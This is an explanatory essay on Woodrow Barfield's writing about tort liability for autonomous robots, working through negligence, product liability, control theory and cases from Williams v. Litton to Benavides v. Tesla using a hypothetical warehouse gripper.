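# Woodrow Barfield on liability for autonomous and artificially intelligent robots

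## Barfield, his 2018 article and the tort law it uses

Woodrow Barfield is an engineer and lawyer who writes about the law of robots and artificial intelligence. In 2018 he published *Liability for Autonomous and Artificially Intelligent Robots* in *Paladyn, Journal of Behavioral Robotics*. The article asks who is liable when a robot working without human supervision injures someone or damages property. This question belongs to tort law, the law of civil wrongs for which an injured person can claim compensation. Barfield has a doctorate in engineering from Purdue University, a law degree and a master's in intellectual property law. As a professor at the University of Washington, he directed the Sensory Engineering Laboratory and worked on wearable computers and virtual reality. *Professor Woodrow (Woody) Barfield*, a profile from Lifeboat, a nonprofit concerned with technological risk, also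 lists him as senior editor of *Presence: Teleoperators and Virtual Environments*, a journal partly about machines that people control from a distance. That role may be the best clue to how an engineer came to write about liability for robots with no person at the controls.

Most of Barfield's legal work takes the form of handbooks. He edited *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Algorithms*, which has several chapters on tort. With the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo, he wrote *Advanced Introduction to Law and Artificial Intelligence* and edited the *Research Handbook on the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, now in its second edition (2025). Yueh-Hsuan Weng joined them as an editor of the 46-chapter *Cambridge Handbook of the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*. Announcing that volume, Barfield (2024) thought it possible that machines would overtake human intelligence by mid-century.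 He is much more conservative on liability, where he starts from doctrines that American courts have used for decades. He did so again in *A Systems and Control Theory Approach for Law and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), where he argued that lawyers should look at how an AI system controls itself internally as well as at what it does.

### The 2018 article

Barfield's eleven-page article is about robots that operate outside "human supervisory control", an engineering term for an arrangement in which a person sets a machine its task, watches it and steps in when something goes wrong. He writes in the abstract that when such a robot does harm, it may be difficult to determine who is at fault and therefore liable. He reviews existing law on product liability and negligence, then discusses different approaches to allocating liability as robots become more intelligent and autonomous. He does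 not state a preference among these approaches in the abstract.

That wording conflates fault with liability. Negligence depends on fault, but strict product liability, at least in principle, does not require it. One of the two bodies of law under review therefore offers a way round the difficulty that prompted the article.

Under current law a robot cannot be a legal person, as Barfield, Weng and Pagallo note in *Introduction to the Law, Policy, and Regulation for Human–Robot Interaction*, the opening chapter of their handbook. It owns nothing, owes no duties and cannot be a party to a lawsuit, so a human being or a company has to pay any damages.

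### Negligence

Suppose a warehouse runs a robot arm on a wheeled base, which lifts crates off the shelves and carries them to a loading bay. Nobody drives it and nobody watches it. A worker from a haulage firm, there to collect a delivery, reaches in to straighten a crate, and the gripper closes and crushes her hand. (It matters that she works for somebody else. In most of the United States an employee hurt on the job claims on the employer's compensation insurance and cannot sue the employer for negligence, which is one reason why suits over factory robots tend to go after the companies that built them.)

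Negligence is liability for harm that results from a failure to take reasonable care, where the defendant owed that care to the injured person. The worker has to prove four things against whichever defendant she picks:

1. Duty. The defendant owed her reasonable care. A business that lets delivery crews onto its floor does, and so does a company that makes machines for use around people.
2. Breach. The defendant took less care than a reasonable person in the same position would have taken. Perhaps the warehouse had twice seen the arm snatch at moving objects that month and kept it running.
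3. Causation. The breach led to the injury. If the arm would have crushed her hand even after a proper inspection, the missed inspection is beside the point.
4. Damage. She suffered a loss that the law compensates, here the hand, the surgeon's bill and the lost wages.

Some writers count three elements, as *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018) does, by folding damage into causation. Nothing turns on the number.

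Foreseeability matters throughout the inquiry. The test is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected this kind of harm. A hand caught in a gripper is easy to foresee. The kind of injury must have been predictable, but the exact sequence of events need not have been. This condition is harder to apply to robots whose behaviour comes from training than to a conveyor belt.

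If the worker was also careless, most American courts either reduce her award by her share of the fault or award her nothing if her share exceeds the defendant's, according to the legal appendix of *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025). If her losses are $100,000 and a jury assigns her 60 per cent of the fault for reaching past a painted line, she collects $40,000 under the first rule and nothing under the second.

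Defendants in robot cases rely heavily on the argument that the victim was negligent. When an industrial robot crushed and killed Wanda Holbrook while she was repairing machinery in a factory, her husband sued five companies that had helped to design, build and install it. All five responded that the negligence was hers, according to the trade publication The Robot Report.

### Defective products

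Under strict product liability, a maker or seller is liable for harm from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. The worker has to show that the product had a defect, meaning a flaw that makes it legally unsafe, and that the defect caused her injury, but she no longer has to show that anyone was careless. American courts generally recognize three kinds of defect, which are set out in the products volume of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of the case law by the American Law Institute.

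A manufacturing defect is a departure from the maker's own plans. If a bad solder joint made this arm's force sensor read low, so that the gripper squeezed harder than the design allowed, the arm has a manufacturing defect that arms from other batches do not. A design defect is in every unit. For example, the factory may have built the arm exactly as drawn, but the designers set a single gripping force, strong enough for the heaviest crate, and gave the arm no way to tell cardboard from fingers. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* describes such a defect as a feature that presents more risk than benefit. The last kind of defect is in the instructions or warnings, such as a manual that does not mention that the arm can pause for several seconds and then close again.

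How strict product liability is depends on the type of defect. The manufacturer is liable for the bad solder joint even if its factory took every reasonable care. For a design defect, the Restatement's test is whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, which is close to asking whether the designers were careless. The worker's lawyer would probably need an engineer to describe the better gripper. A claimant who moves from negligence to product liability therefore gains less than the word "strict" suggests, at least when the complaint is about how the robot was meant to work.

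The Restatement's definition also depends on the product's condition at the time of sale or distribution, which suits a ladder better than a machine that keeps changing after the customer receives it.

The malfunction doctrine lets a claimant prove a defect from the circumstances of a failure, without identifying the exact flaw. This helps when the accident destroyed the part or the fault left no trace. If a robot arm was nearly new, the warehouse had used it normally, and nothing else explains why its gripper closed with no item to pick up and caught someone's hand, a court may infer that the arm was defective when it left the factory.

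All of this applies only to products, and a robot's decisions come from software. Courts and scholars have argued for decades over whether software is a product or a service. If it is a service, its developer may be liable only for negligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* reports two opposite views. Gerstner leans towards calling software a product, because a court had already called electricity one. Cole finds that label "partially applicable at best" for AI systems and prefers to treat them as services. In 2021, a federal court in Michigan treated software as a product in the Holbrook litigation. Alexander (2021), writing on the Drug and Device Law blog, believed it was the first decision to do so under a state's product liability law. The European Union has since settled the question by legislation. Its new Product Liability Directive covers software and AI, and *AI product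 liability under EU and Canadian laws*, a 2026 review, contrasts this approach with the American one. The dispute matters less for the warehouse arm, because a buyer gets the gripper and its code as one machine, but it matters a great deal if the worker wants to sue a separate company that wrote only the code.

### Liability without a defect, and liability for someone else's wrong

Strict liability also applies to abnormally dangerous activities, under a separate doctrine that is easy to confuse with product liability. Someone who carries on such an activity, the textbook example being blasting with explosives, is liable for the harm it causes even if they took every precaution and their equipment had no defects. The claimant must show that the activity is highly risky even when everyone is careful, and that it is not in common use.

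A court would probably not treat the use of a warehouse robot arm as an abnormally dangerous activity, because such machines are now ordinary and fences, sensors and slower speeds reduce the danger. An injured worker would then have to prove a defect or a breach of duty. In discussing where existing tort law falls short for AI-based robots, Rachum-Twaig (2020) treats strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities separately from strict products liability. The distinction matters because calls for "strict liability for robots" can mean either doctrine, and the claimant must prove very different things under each.

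Vicarious liability is one party's liability for another's wrong because of their relationship, typically that of employer and employee. If a technician employed by the warehouse had negligently switched off the arm's safety stop to get through a busy shift, the warehouse would be liable even if it had hired, trained and supervised the technician impeccably. An employer can be liable without any fault of its own, provided the employee committed a wrong in the course of the job.

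Without the technician, the doctrine does not apply, because the arm that closed its gripper owed nobody a duty and so could not breach one. Several writers have still compared robots with employees, and *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* starts from the worry that nobody will be able to trace such harm to a human wrong. But the comparison gets weaker the more independently a machine behaves. Vladeck (2014) points out in *Machines Without Principals* that under ordinary agency law, an agent who defies instructions and goes off on a "frolic and detour" stops being an agent. His example is HAL, the murderous computer of *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which by that reasoning became the agent of no one.

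### Whom to sue, and what changes when the operator goes

The worker's lawyer would begin with the manufacturer of the arm, which is responsible for design, assembly and warnings. The software that decides when to grip may come from a different developer, and the force sensor from a component supplier. The robot's owner could be a leasing company that has never seen it. The operator is the business that runs it day to day and chose to do so with delivery crews walking about. Often an integrator has also installed the arm and configured it for the building. More than one of them may be liable, and each has a reason to blame the others. Shaik (2026), in *Liability Allocation in Autonomous Industrial Systems*, describes an injured worker's claim that took 14 months to resolve. The component supplier said its part was within tolerance, and the insurer said the policy excluded "autonomous decision-making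 errors".

Lawsuits over machinery have always involved several companies, so the number of defendants cannot be the whole difficulty. If a forklift driver, rather than a robot, had crushed the worker's hand while glancing at a phone, the breach would have a time, a place and a person, and a witness might well have seen it. The driver's employer would be vicariously liable, and the worker could win without knowing how forklifts work.

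With the robot, neither step applies, because there was no driver to be careless and so no driver's wrong for an employer to answer for. If anyone was at fault, it was someone who made a decision months earlier about the gripper, the training data, the floor plan or the maintenance schedule, with no particular victim in mind.

Liability can depend heavily on whether a human was supervising the machine. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) discusses a suit against General Motors over a self-driving test car that struck a motorcyclist, in which the parties disputed how much of the driving was done by the safety driver and how much by the system. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) considers a case with no human supervisor, in which a teaching robot injures someone at a school. The victim could claim against the manufacturer, the providers of the AI components or the company running the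 lessons, but probably not against the school, because the robot was meant to work without a teacher supervising it.

*Law Proofing the Future* maintains that courts can assign responsibility for such accidents under long-standing doctrine. That seems right as to the rules, since every doctrine above applies to the warehouse arm without amendment, but proof is harder. The forklift case needs a witness, while the robot case, according to *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, needs an expert to examine the machine's design, its AI systems, its control decisions and any means of oversight its users had. The worker has to pay for that expert before she knows which of the companies, if any, was at fault.

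## Barfield's case for applying negligence and product liability to robots

Barfield's 2021 article is largely about what an expert examining the robot should look for. He wants courts to consider the input data, the algorithms that processed it and the internal structure that produced the result.

The argument is strongest for a machine that nobody supervises, because proof of causation then has to focus on the system's own behaviour, as *Liability regimes in the age of AI* explains. That behaviour still depends on people's choices, such as how sharply the warehouse arm should react when a sensor reading is off, and a court can ask the usual questions about each of them. On this view courts can reach most robot injuries without any new doctrine, provided lawyers bring them a kind of evidence that they rarely ask for. (Barfield's own aims are wider. He also wants legislators to take account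 of control structure when they write new law for AI.)

### Feedback, feedforward and the matching legal claims

Control theory is the branch of engineering that studies how to make a system's output follow a target. An open-loop system acts without measuring the result. A toaster runs for its set time whether or not the bread is burning, and an open-loop gripper sends the same current to its motor whatever is between its fingers.

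Under closed-loop control, a sensor measures the output, the system subtracts that measurement from the target to get the error, and a controller uses the error to correct the output. A closed-loop gripper can loosen its grip when it squeezes too hard. Barfield's everyday example is a car's cruise control, which measures speed and adjusts the throttle.

Feedback control only reacts, so on a downhill stretch it responds after the car has already sped up. Feedforward control can act earlier, for example by using GPS to detect the slope ahead and easing the throttle, but this works only if the designers predicted the disturbance and its effect. Barfield links this directly to foreseeability. If a disturbance the designers didn't plan for leads to an injury, a court can ask whether they should have expected it.

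He attaches claims to other failures too:

| What went wrong | Claim, according to Barfield |
|---|---|
| The system has no feedback, so nothing corrects a bad output | Negligence in design, and not strict product liability |
| The designers made no allowance for a foreseeable disturbance | Negligence |
| The components are not "reasonably competent" to work together | Negligence by the manufacturer |
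| The controller malfunctions | Strict product liability or negligence, depending on the facts |
| The controller works as designed but harm still follows | A claim about some other part of the design, unless the operator was at fault |
| The data are corrupt or the algorithm is biased | A claim that the decision violated someone's rights |
| The accident left too little of the machine to examine | The malfunction doctrine, using circumstantial evidence |

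These categories overlap, and Barfield lists a more careful mapping of control theory onto the elements of legal claims as future work. Applying the categories also requires access to the machine. In one of his examples, a Michigan computer system called MiDAS wrongly determined, with no human input, that someone had defrauded the state's unemployment insurance, and then intercepted that person's tax refunds for two years. Barfield does not know whether MiDAS had a feedback loop, so he analyses it both ways. That is reasonable in a tutorial, but a claimant in court would have to find out whether the system had one.

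### A gripper that misses its target

The one controller that Barfield sets out mathematically is the proportional controller, whose correction grows in proportion to the error:

control action = gain × error + steady-state action

The gain is a number that sets how strongly the controller reacts. The steady-state action is what it supplies when there is no error.

Barfield gives no worked numbers, so take an invented and much simplified gripper whose force equals the control action. It has been holding crates at 20 newtons, with a steady-state action of 20. The warehouse starts handling heavier crates and raises the target to 30, but nobody changes the steady-state action. Once the gripper settles, its force is 30 minus the error, so:

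30 − error = gain × error + 20

error = 10 / (gain + 1)

At a gain of 4, the gripper stops at 28 newtons, 2 short of the target, and at a gain of 9 it stops 1 newton short. No finite gain brings the error to zero, because with no error the controller would supply only the old 20 newtons. Barfield says more generally that in most systems, proportional control never entirely removes the error.

A shortfall of two newtons might be enough to let a crate slip onto someone's foot. The gripper can also squeeze too hard. If the warehouse lowers the target from 20 newtons to 10 for fragile boxes, the gripper settles at 12 with a gain of 4. The designer could have calculated all this before building anything, and a company that lets customers change the target could hardly argue that the result was unforeseeable. Foreseeability does not settle breach, since the shortfall may be well within a sensible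 safety margin. But the standard fix is to add a term that accumulates the error over time and keeps correcting the grip until the error is gone. Barfield mentions this kind of controller but leaves it outside his tutorial. Its existence may be the most useful fact in the example for a claimant, because her expert can point to it as a safer design.

Raising the gain reduces the steady error, but it can be dangerous because real motors lag behind their commands. Suppose that at each step the gripper covers only a tenth of the gap between its present force and the commanded force. With a gain of 9, the force goes from 20 newtons to 29 in one step and stays there. With a gain of 24, it should settle at 29.6, but instead it jumps to 44, drops to 8, jumps to 62 and keeps swinging more widely until the gripper reaches a mechanical limit. Barfield also warns that a controller that is too sensitive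 over-corrects, starts to oscillate and may break something. The designer has to weigh a small, steady error against the risk of large swings, and an expert can ask to see how the company made that choice.

"Error" here means only a departure from the target. A gripper that closes on a hand at exactly its 30-newton target has no error, and the legal question is whether 30 newtons was a reasonable target for a machine working near people. Barfield's approach can address this because his checklist for a robot that applies too much force starts with the input parameters, before the algorithms and the mechanical structure. The manufacturer also cannot settle the question with a specification that assumes nobody will enter the aisle. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a document the defendant drafted does not determine what a reasonable person would have foreseen.

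Barfield acknowledges that his examples are simple. Most have one feedback loop, while most AI-controlled systems have many, and he accepts that a system without an identifiable control structure is harder to describe in these terms. He maintains that the basic ideas still apply. This is plausible for an arm with a dozen conventional loops, although hiring the expert will cost more. It is less obvious for an arm that learned its behaviour from data. Barfield mostly leaves moral dilemmas aside, but suggests that a system could refer them to a human or, when time is too short, choose the least harmful option under priorities that policymakers have set in advance.

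### A robot death in 1979

Barfield's earliest example is the death of Robert Williams, who worked at a Ford plant in Michigan with an automated storage system that Litton Systems had designed and built. On 26 January 1979 he went up to the third level of the storage area to investigate a malfunction, and a transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. Sullivan (1987) gives this account in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, for the Michigan Court of Appeals; others date the death a day earlier. Williams's estate sued Litton, alleging negligent design and manufacture, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability.

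According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family claimed that the one-ton robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a warning noise. After deliberating for two and a half hours, the jury found Litton liable for negligence and breach of implied warranty (a seller's unstated promise that goods are fit for use) and awarded $10 million. The parties then settled for less, without Litton admitting anything.

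Barfield cites the case to show that a control structure may not account for every event, which he connects to foreseeability. In his terms, a worker in the racks was a disturbance, and if the family was right, the vehicle had no way to respond to it. The case is good evidence that ordinary tort law could handle a robot death more than forty years ago. It is weaker evidence that courts need control theory, because a juror can conclude that a one-ton vehicle should make a noise without knowing its controller's gain.

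Litton then tried to recover its money from Ford, asserting that Ford had not sent Williams for training and had let him into the storage area while the lockout system was off. Writing for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Levin (1989) rejected the claim. Ford had not expressly agreed to cover Litton's losses, the claims against Litton concerned only its own fault, and workers' compensation law shielded Ford, as an employer, from having to contribute. Even if an engineer had proved that Ford was mostly to blame, Litton would still have had to pay.

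### Two cars that accelerated on their own

*Jarvis v. Ford Motor Company*, the only case that Barfield analyses at length, is about a minivan's cruise control. In July 1991 Kathleen Jarvis started her six-day-old Ford Aerostar with her foot lightly on the brake. The engine revved and the van "took off". She pumped the brake with both feet but could not stop. The van travelled about 330 feet and overturned in a ditch, and Jarvis suffered a head injury that kept her from returning to her job. Sotomayor (2002) gave this account for a federal appeals court, stating the facts in the way most favourable to Jarvis, as the procedure required.

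Barfield describes the plaintiff's two experts as offering different theories of the accident, but in the court's opinion the theories complement each other. Samuel Sero, an electrical engineer, explained why the van might have sped up. Two simultaneous electrical faults could have sent current to the device that opens the throttle, and heat or moisture could have caused them without leaving a trace. George Pope, who reconstructed the accident, explained why the van might not have stopped. The brakes got their extra force from engine vacuum, which an engine at full throttle does not supply, and one and a half hard presses of the pedal could use up the vacuum reserve.

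Ford argued instead that Jarvis had pressed the wrong pedal. Its expert, Victor DeClercq, agreed that the throttle would have opened if both of the wires Sero pointed to had shorted, but he had found the ground wire intact. Ford also maintained that a mechanical "dump valve" would have closed the throttle as soon as Jarvis braked. But the jury heard from five other Aerostar drivers with similar stories and learned that Ford had received reports of sudden acceleration in 560 Aerostars.

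The jury found that the cruise control was not "designed in a defective manner", but found Ford negligent in designing it. It put 65 per cent of the fault on Ford and 35 per cent on Jarvis. The trial judge then entered judgment for Ford, partly because Sero had not shown that the faults were likely to happen. The appeals court reinstated the verdict. Sotomayor applied New York's version of the malfunction doctrine, so Jarvis did not have to prove a specific defect. In deciding whether Ford had used reasonable care, jurors could weigh a rare but possibly catastrophic failure against Sero's proposed remedy, a switch that would cut the power when the cruise control was not in use and would cost a few dollars at most.

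Barfield overstates the point when he concludes that an understanding of the feedback loops was "necessary for resolving the dispute", because the court held that Jarvis could win without establishing what had gone wrong inside the van. Sero's evidence still helped her. It showed that her account was physically possible, and it supported the argument for a cheap switch, which nobody could have made just by watching the van from outside.

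The driver's case relied heavily on her own testimony. Sotomayor wrote that the driver would have had to rely more on scientific evidence if rescuers had found her unconscious, with no memory of the accident and no witnesses. In a later case against Ford, published by the New York Courts, the malfunction doctrine again depended on a driver's testimony, this time that the car had accelerated in reverse with no foot on the gas. A robot has no driver to testify, and although the warehouse worker can say that the gripper closed on her hand, she does not know what command it had received or whether somebody had changed its settings that morning. Barfield's approach is therefore likely to matter more in robot cases than in the case he used to illustrate it.

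He cites *Watson v. Ford Motor Company* only in passing, as an example of litigation over malfunctioning cruise control. The choice is odd, because South Carolina's Supreme Court found no admissible evidence that the cruise control was defective. Sonya Watson's story was much like Jarvis's. She set the cruise control in a 1995 Ford Explorer, felt the car accelerate and pumped the brakes without effect. The car rolled four times, leaving her quadriplegic and killing her passenger, Patricia Carter. A jury awarded $18 million, but Toal (2010) reversed the verdict and entered judgment for Ford.

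The main reason was the expert evidence. Antony Anderson, an electrical engineer, blamed electromagnetic interference, meaning stray signals that disturb a circuit. He had worked on large generators and had no experience with cruise control. He had never tested or published his theory, and he said nobody could reproduce the malfunction in a test. He claimed twisted pairs of wire would have prevented it, but did not explain how to add them to the system and offered no evidence that the change was affordable. The court also excluded testimony about other Explorers, partly because nothing showed that interference had caused those incidents. It added that a malfunction alone does not make the manufacturer liable. Justice Pleicones agreed that the expert should not have testified, but would have sent the case back to the trial court. He quoted the trial judge's view that the circumstantial evidence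 was enough, because Watson had presented evidence against every other cause, including the floor mat that Ford suspected.

Some of the difference between the two results comes from state law, since New York was readier to let a jury infer a defect. The rest comes from the quality of the experts' work. Sero had reproduced his electrical faults on a model of the circuit, and Ford disputed only whether they would happen on the road. The trial judge in *Jarvis* excluded his interference theory because Sero had neither reproduced the effect nor seen it happen. So looking inside the machine helps a claimant if her expert can reproduce the failure. This might be easier with a robot than with a 1990s car, because a controller that already measures force can also record it, but the manufacturer decides whether it does.

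### Missing feedback as a design defect

Barfield's treatment of open-loop systems is harder to defend. He places harm from a lack of feedback under negligence in design and "not strict products liability law". He first assumes that the product has no manufacturing or design defect and that its warnings were adequate, so in a sense his conclusion is true by assumption. But he assumes too much, because the lack of feedback may itself be a design defect. For many machines without feedback, adding it is the obvious candidate for the reasonable alternative design in the Restatement's test.

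If the manufacturer of a warehouse gripper could have fitted a force sensor and a loop that stops the motor at an unexpected reading, at modest cost and without making the arm useless for crates, then leaving them out looks like a design defect. Sero proposed a similar safeguard in *Jarvis* when he suggested adding, besides the switch, a relay that would sense the electrical fault and stop the acceleration. The lawsuit over Wanda Holbrook's death also treats missing or failed safeguards as defects. According to Khoury, in *Robot Makers Sued After Robot Kills Michigan Worker*, it alleges that the robot should never have been able to reach the area where she was working, and that the accident is itself proof of a design defect.

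The *Jarvis* verdict supports Barfield less than it appears to. The jury found negligence without a defect, but the appeals court did not endorse that combination. It let the verdict stand because Ford had objected too late, and it described New York law on the overlap between the two claims as unsettled. The dissenting judge called the findings irreconcilable and wanted a new trial. The jury instruction on negligent design, which Barfield reproduces, also first required jurors to find that the cruise control was defective.

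An open-loop machine is not necessarily defective. A fence may protect people better than a sensor, and *Watson* shows that a claim can fail if the claimant names an alternative design without showing that it would work. Expectations also change as safeguards become common. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that regulators have made automatic emergency braking compulsory in new light vehicles, and that work safety legislation can require a suitable, available control unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

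The warehouse worker's lawyer should therefore plead both claims. Strict liability may add little against the manufacturer, but it could matter much more against the distributor that sold the arm, because the distributor didn't design it and may not have been careless.

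## Whether fault and defect rules can handle robots that learn

An engineer chose the simplified gripper's gain, and the warehouse set its target force. The makers of many newer robots instead train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of internal values called weights. Training adjusts the weights, from examples or practice, until the robot does its job well, so no engineer writes a rule for how hard to grip a wet cardboard box.

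Suppose the warehouse arm learned this way and picked up a habit of snapping shut whenever a crate starts to slide. The habit saved a lot of stock in practice runs. Then a crate slides as the delivery worker straightens it, and the gripper closes on her hand. The manufacturer can answer each of her claims by arguing that it trained and tested the arm carefully, so there was no breach; that nobody chose or predicted the habit, so the harm was not foreseeable; and that the arm behaves as its training made it behave, like every other arm in the range, so it is unclear what the defect is. Rachum-Twaig finds such replies strong enough to conclude that neither negligence nor product liability gives an adequate framework for AI-based robots, because people can neither predict nor explain what the robots do.

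### Karnow on foreseeability and Bathaee on opacity

Judge Curtis Karnow made the foreseeability argument early, in *The application of traditional tort theory to embodied machine intelligence* (2013). He treats foreseeability as central to tort liability and suggests that negligence and strict liability are both likely to be insufficient against companies that sell or use autonomous robots. Foreseeability matters in strict liability too, because the test for a design defect also involves foreseeable risks. But Karnow defines "autonomous" narrowly enough to exclude the drones of the time, armed or unarmed, so he was not predicting that tort law would fail for the robots then in use. He also speculates that robotic intelligence may eventually become susceptible to traditional tort law and change how courts apply its tests.

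Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, starts from evidence instead. Lawyers find out what people knew or expected by cross-examining them and reading their emails. A deep neural network spreads its decision-making across thousands of artificial neurons, and there is no straightforward way to map how it reached a decision. Bathaee adds that a court can infer little about the people behind such a system, because they may not have been able to foresee its decisions.

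Barfield rejects two popular remedies, transparency rules and strict liability. He argues that transparency rules would burden start-ups and could effectively ban systems that nobody knows how to make transparent. Strict liability is meant to make companies take precautions or decide how much financial risk to carry, but he thinks they can do neither for effects they cannot foresee. This second argument is doubtful, because a company that cannot predict any single act can often estimate from testing how frequently its robot will hit something, and an insurer mainly needs that frequency.

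Bathaee proposes a sliding scale. When AI only contributes to a human decision, existing tests should still work to some extent. When it acts alone, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what constraints its creators or users placed on it and how closely they monitored it. A court can investigate the constraints and monitoring without examining the network's inner workings, so Bathaee's position is closer to Barfield's than his title suggests.

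### The exact action and the kind of harm

Lifeboat lists a recorded discussion between Karnow and Barfield on applying traditional tort theory to machine learning. In his 2021 article, Barfield answers that designers are responsible for disturbances they should have predicted, even if they did not. Whether this meets the objection depends on what designers were required to predict.

In negligence, usually only the kind of injury has to be foreseeable. A crushed hand plainly was, even if nobody could have foreseen that this arm would snap shut when a crate slid. The rule exists because the risk that conduct creates is what makes it careless, so liability extends to the harms that made it risky, even when they happen in a strange way.

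The British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) shows the principle. Workers had left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell into the hole while a boy was playing there, and the vapour exploded and burned him badly. Nobody would have expected an explosion, but burns from an unattended lamp were predictable, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability. The learned grip resembles the explosion because it causes a predictable injury in an unexpected way.

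The outcome depends greatly on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing* (1964), someone knocked a cement cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid, and a minute or two later a chemical reaction threw the liquid out and burned a man nearby. The Court of Appeal treated this as a different kind of accident from a splash, and the man lost. The arm's manufacturer will likewise want a narrow description, such as "injury from a learned response to sliding objects", while the worker's lawyer will describe the harm as a crushed hand. The broader description fits better here, because the usual precautions against crushing, such as a force limit or a fence, work regardless of why the arm moved. *The Foreseeability of Human–Artificial Intelligence Interactions* asks whether the interaction between the software and the person was foreseeable, and people do reach for crates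 that are about to fall.

To prove negligence, the worker must show what a reasonable developer would have done differently, as well as that the accident was foreseeable. Almost any robot can foreseeably hit somebody, so if foreseeability were enough, developers would be liable for nearly every accident.

Some harms will also be ones that nobody would have listed in advance. For example, the arm might learn to clear its path by sending a restart signal to the next conveyor, and do so while a mechanic is inside. Conveyor injuries are common, but a gripper designer could fairly say that nobody designing grippers would have thought of one.

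### What an expert can find in a trained robot

Barfield's second answer is that opening the black box shows what went wrong. For a robot arm that learns, this works well for everything around the network. An expert can check whether the force sensor read correctly, whether the hardware capped the motor's force and whether the emergency stop cut the power regardless of the network's commands. If there was no cap, the safer design is easy to describe and price. The training data are also evidence. If every example came from an empty aisle, the developers had made no allowance for a disturbance such as a human hand, and Barfield would call that negligence.

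Test records may be the most useful evidence, because they can show how often a robot is likely to fail even when nobody can predict which act will go wrong. Suppose the developer held a dummy hand near the gripper 10,000 times and the gripper closed on it 3 times. If workers reach in 20 times a day, the company should expect about two crushed hands a year. Even after 3,000 trials with no failures, a common rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials) gives a failure rate of up to 1 in 1,000 at 95 per cent confidence. At 20 reaches a day, that could still mean an accident every 50 days on average, and the calculation holds only if the trials resembled conditions in the warehouse.

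The approach is harder to apply when the expert reaches the network itself. A proportional controller responds to an extra newton of error in the same way every time, but a network's response depends on everything else the robot is sensing. The effect she measures in one situation may be quite different when the light changes or the cardboard is damp. She also won't find a line of code that makes the gripper close when a crate slides. She may be able to demonstrate this behavior by experiment, for instance by replaying the accident with the crate held still, but that would show what triggered the grip without showing why the network learned it.

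Proving a design defect inside the network is even harder. Saying that the robot should have been trained better is not much of an alternative design unless someone shows that different training would have removed this behavior without producing a worse one. Showing that could require building and testing another robot.

If the arm keeps learning after the sale, the manufacturer can also argue that the dangerous behavior did not exist when the arm left the factory, which is when a defect must generally be present under American law. The worker's best reply is that the arm was already defective then, because it could learn to grip people and the company had put no limit on what it could learn.

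### Inferring fault from the log

Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that claimants can often prove fault without finding a faulty line of code. The paper adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an old rule related to the malfunction doctrine, which lets a jury infer negligence from an accident that does not normally happen without it. Casey reasons that fault is a fact like any other, so a claimant can prove it with circumstantial evidence. Modern robots also record their accidents in far more detail than any witness could.

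Barfield's case study is a motorcyclist's suit against General Motors. In December 2017, one of GM's Cruise cars was driving itself through San Francisco at 12 miles an hour. It began to change lanes, moved back into its original lane when a minivan ahead slowed down, and knocked over the motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson in their report, but he alleged in his complaint that the car itself had driven negligently. With a log of positions and speeds, a court could ask whether a careful driver would have moved back into that lane at that moment, regardless of what the software was computing.

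This is the best reply to Bathaee, since courts have always judged conduct without direct access to anyone's thoughts. It works better for cars than for warehouse robot arms, because jurors know what careful driving looks like but few know how often a good gripper grabs the wrong thing. The manufacturer also usually controls the log, which can show that a robot detected a hand and closed its gripper anyway, but not why.

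### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury trial over Tesla's Autopilot has tested some of this. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Model S through Key Largo with Autopilot engaged. He had pressed the accelerator, taking the car to 62 miles an hour and overriding Autopilot's limit of 45 for that kind of road. He dropped his phone, and as he reached down for it the car ran a stop sign and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* (2025), McGee settled separately, and this was the first Autopilot case with a victim from outside the car to reach trial.

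The plaintiffs brought four claims against Tesla: defective design, failure to warn, defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation. Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the last two before trial (Stempel, 2025). The jury therefore never decided whether Tesla was negligent. Foreseeability was still relevant because Florida's tests for a design defect refer to foreseeable uses and risks.

The evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) resembles what Casey's article describes. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it did not sound an alarm or brake. Autopilot shut itself off about 1.65 seconds before the crash, for no stated reason. Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, could not tell whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency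 brakes or the brakes had failed independently. The plaintiffs called the relationship between these systems "opaque".

On Bathaee's account that should have been a serious obstacle, but Bloom let the design claim go to trial because the experts had identified defects that a jury could understand without solving the mystery. Drivers could switch on Autopilot on roads that Tesla's own manual ruled out, and the car did too little to keep them attentive. McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, and could restore Autopilot by shifting into park and back into drive. As an example of a safer design, the plaintiffs cited General Motors' Super Cruise, which they said would not operate outside the conditions it was built for.

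In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Hoodline's *Miami Judge Tells Tesla to Pay Up* (2026) puts total compensatory damages at $129 million. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that $59 million of this was for Benavides Leon's parents. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

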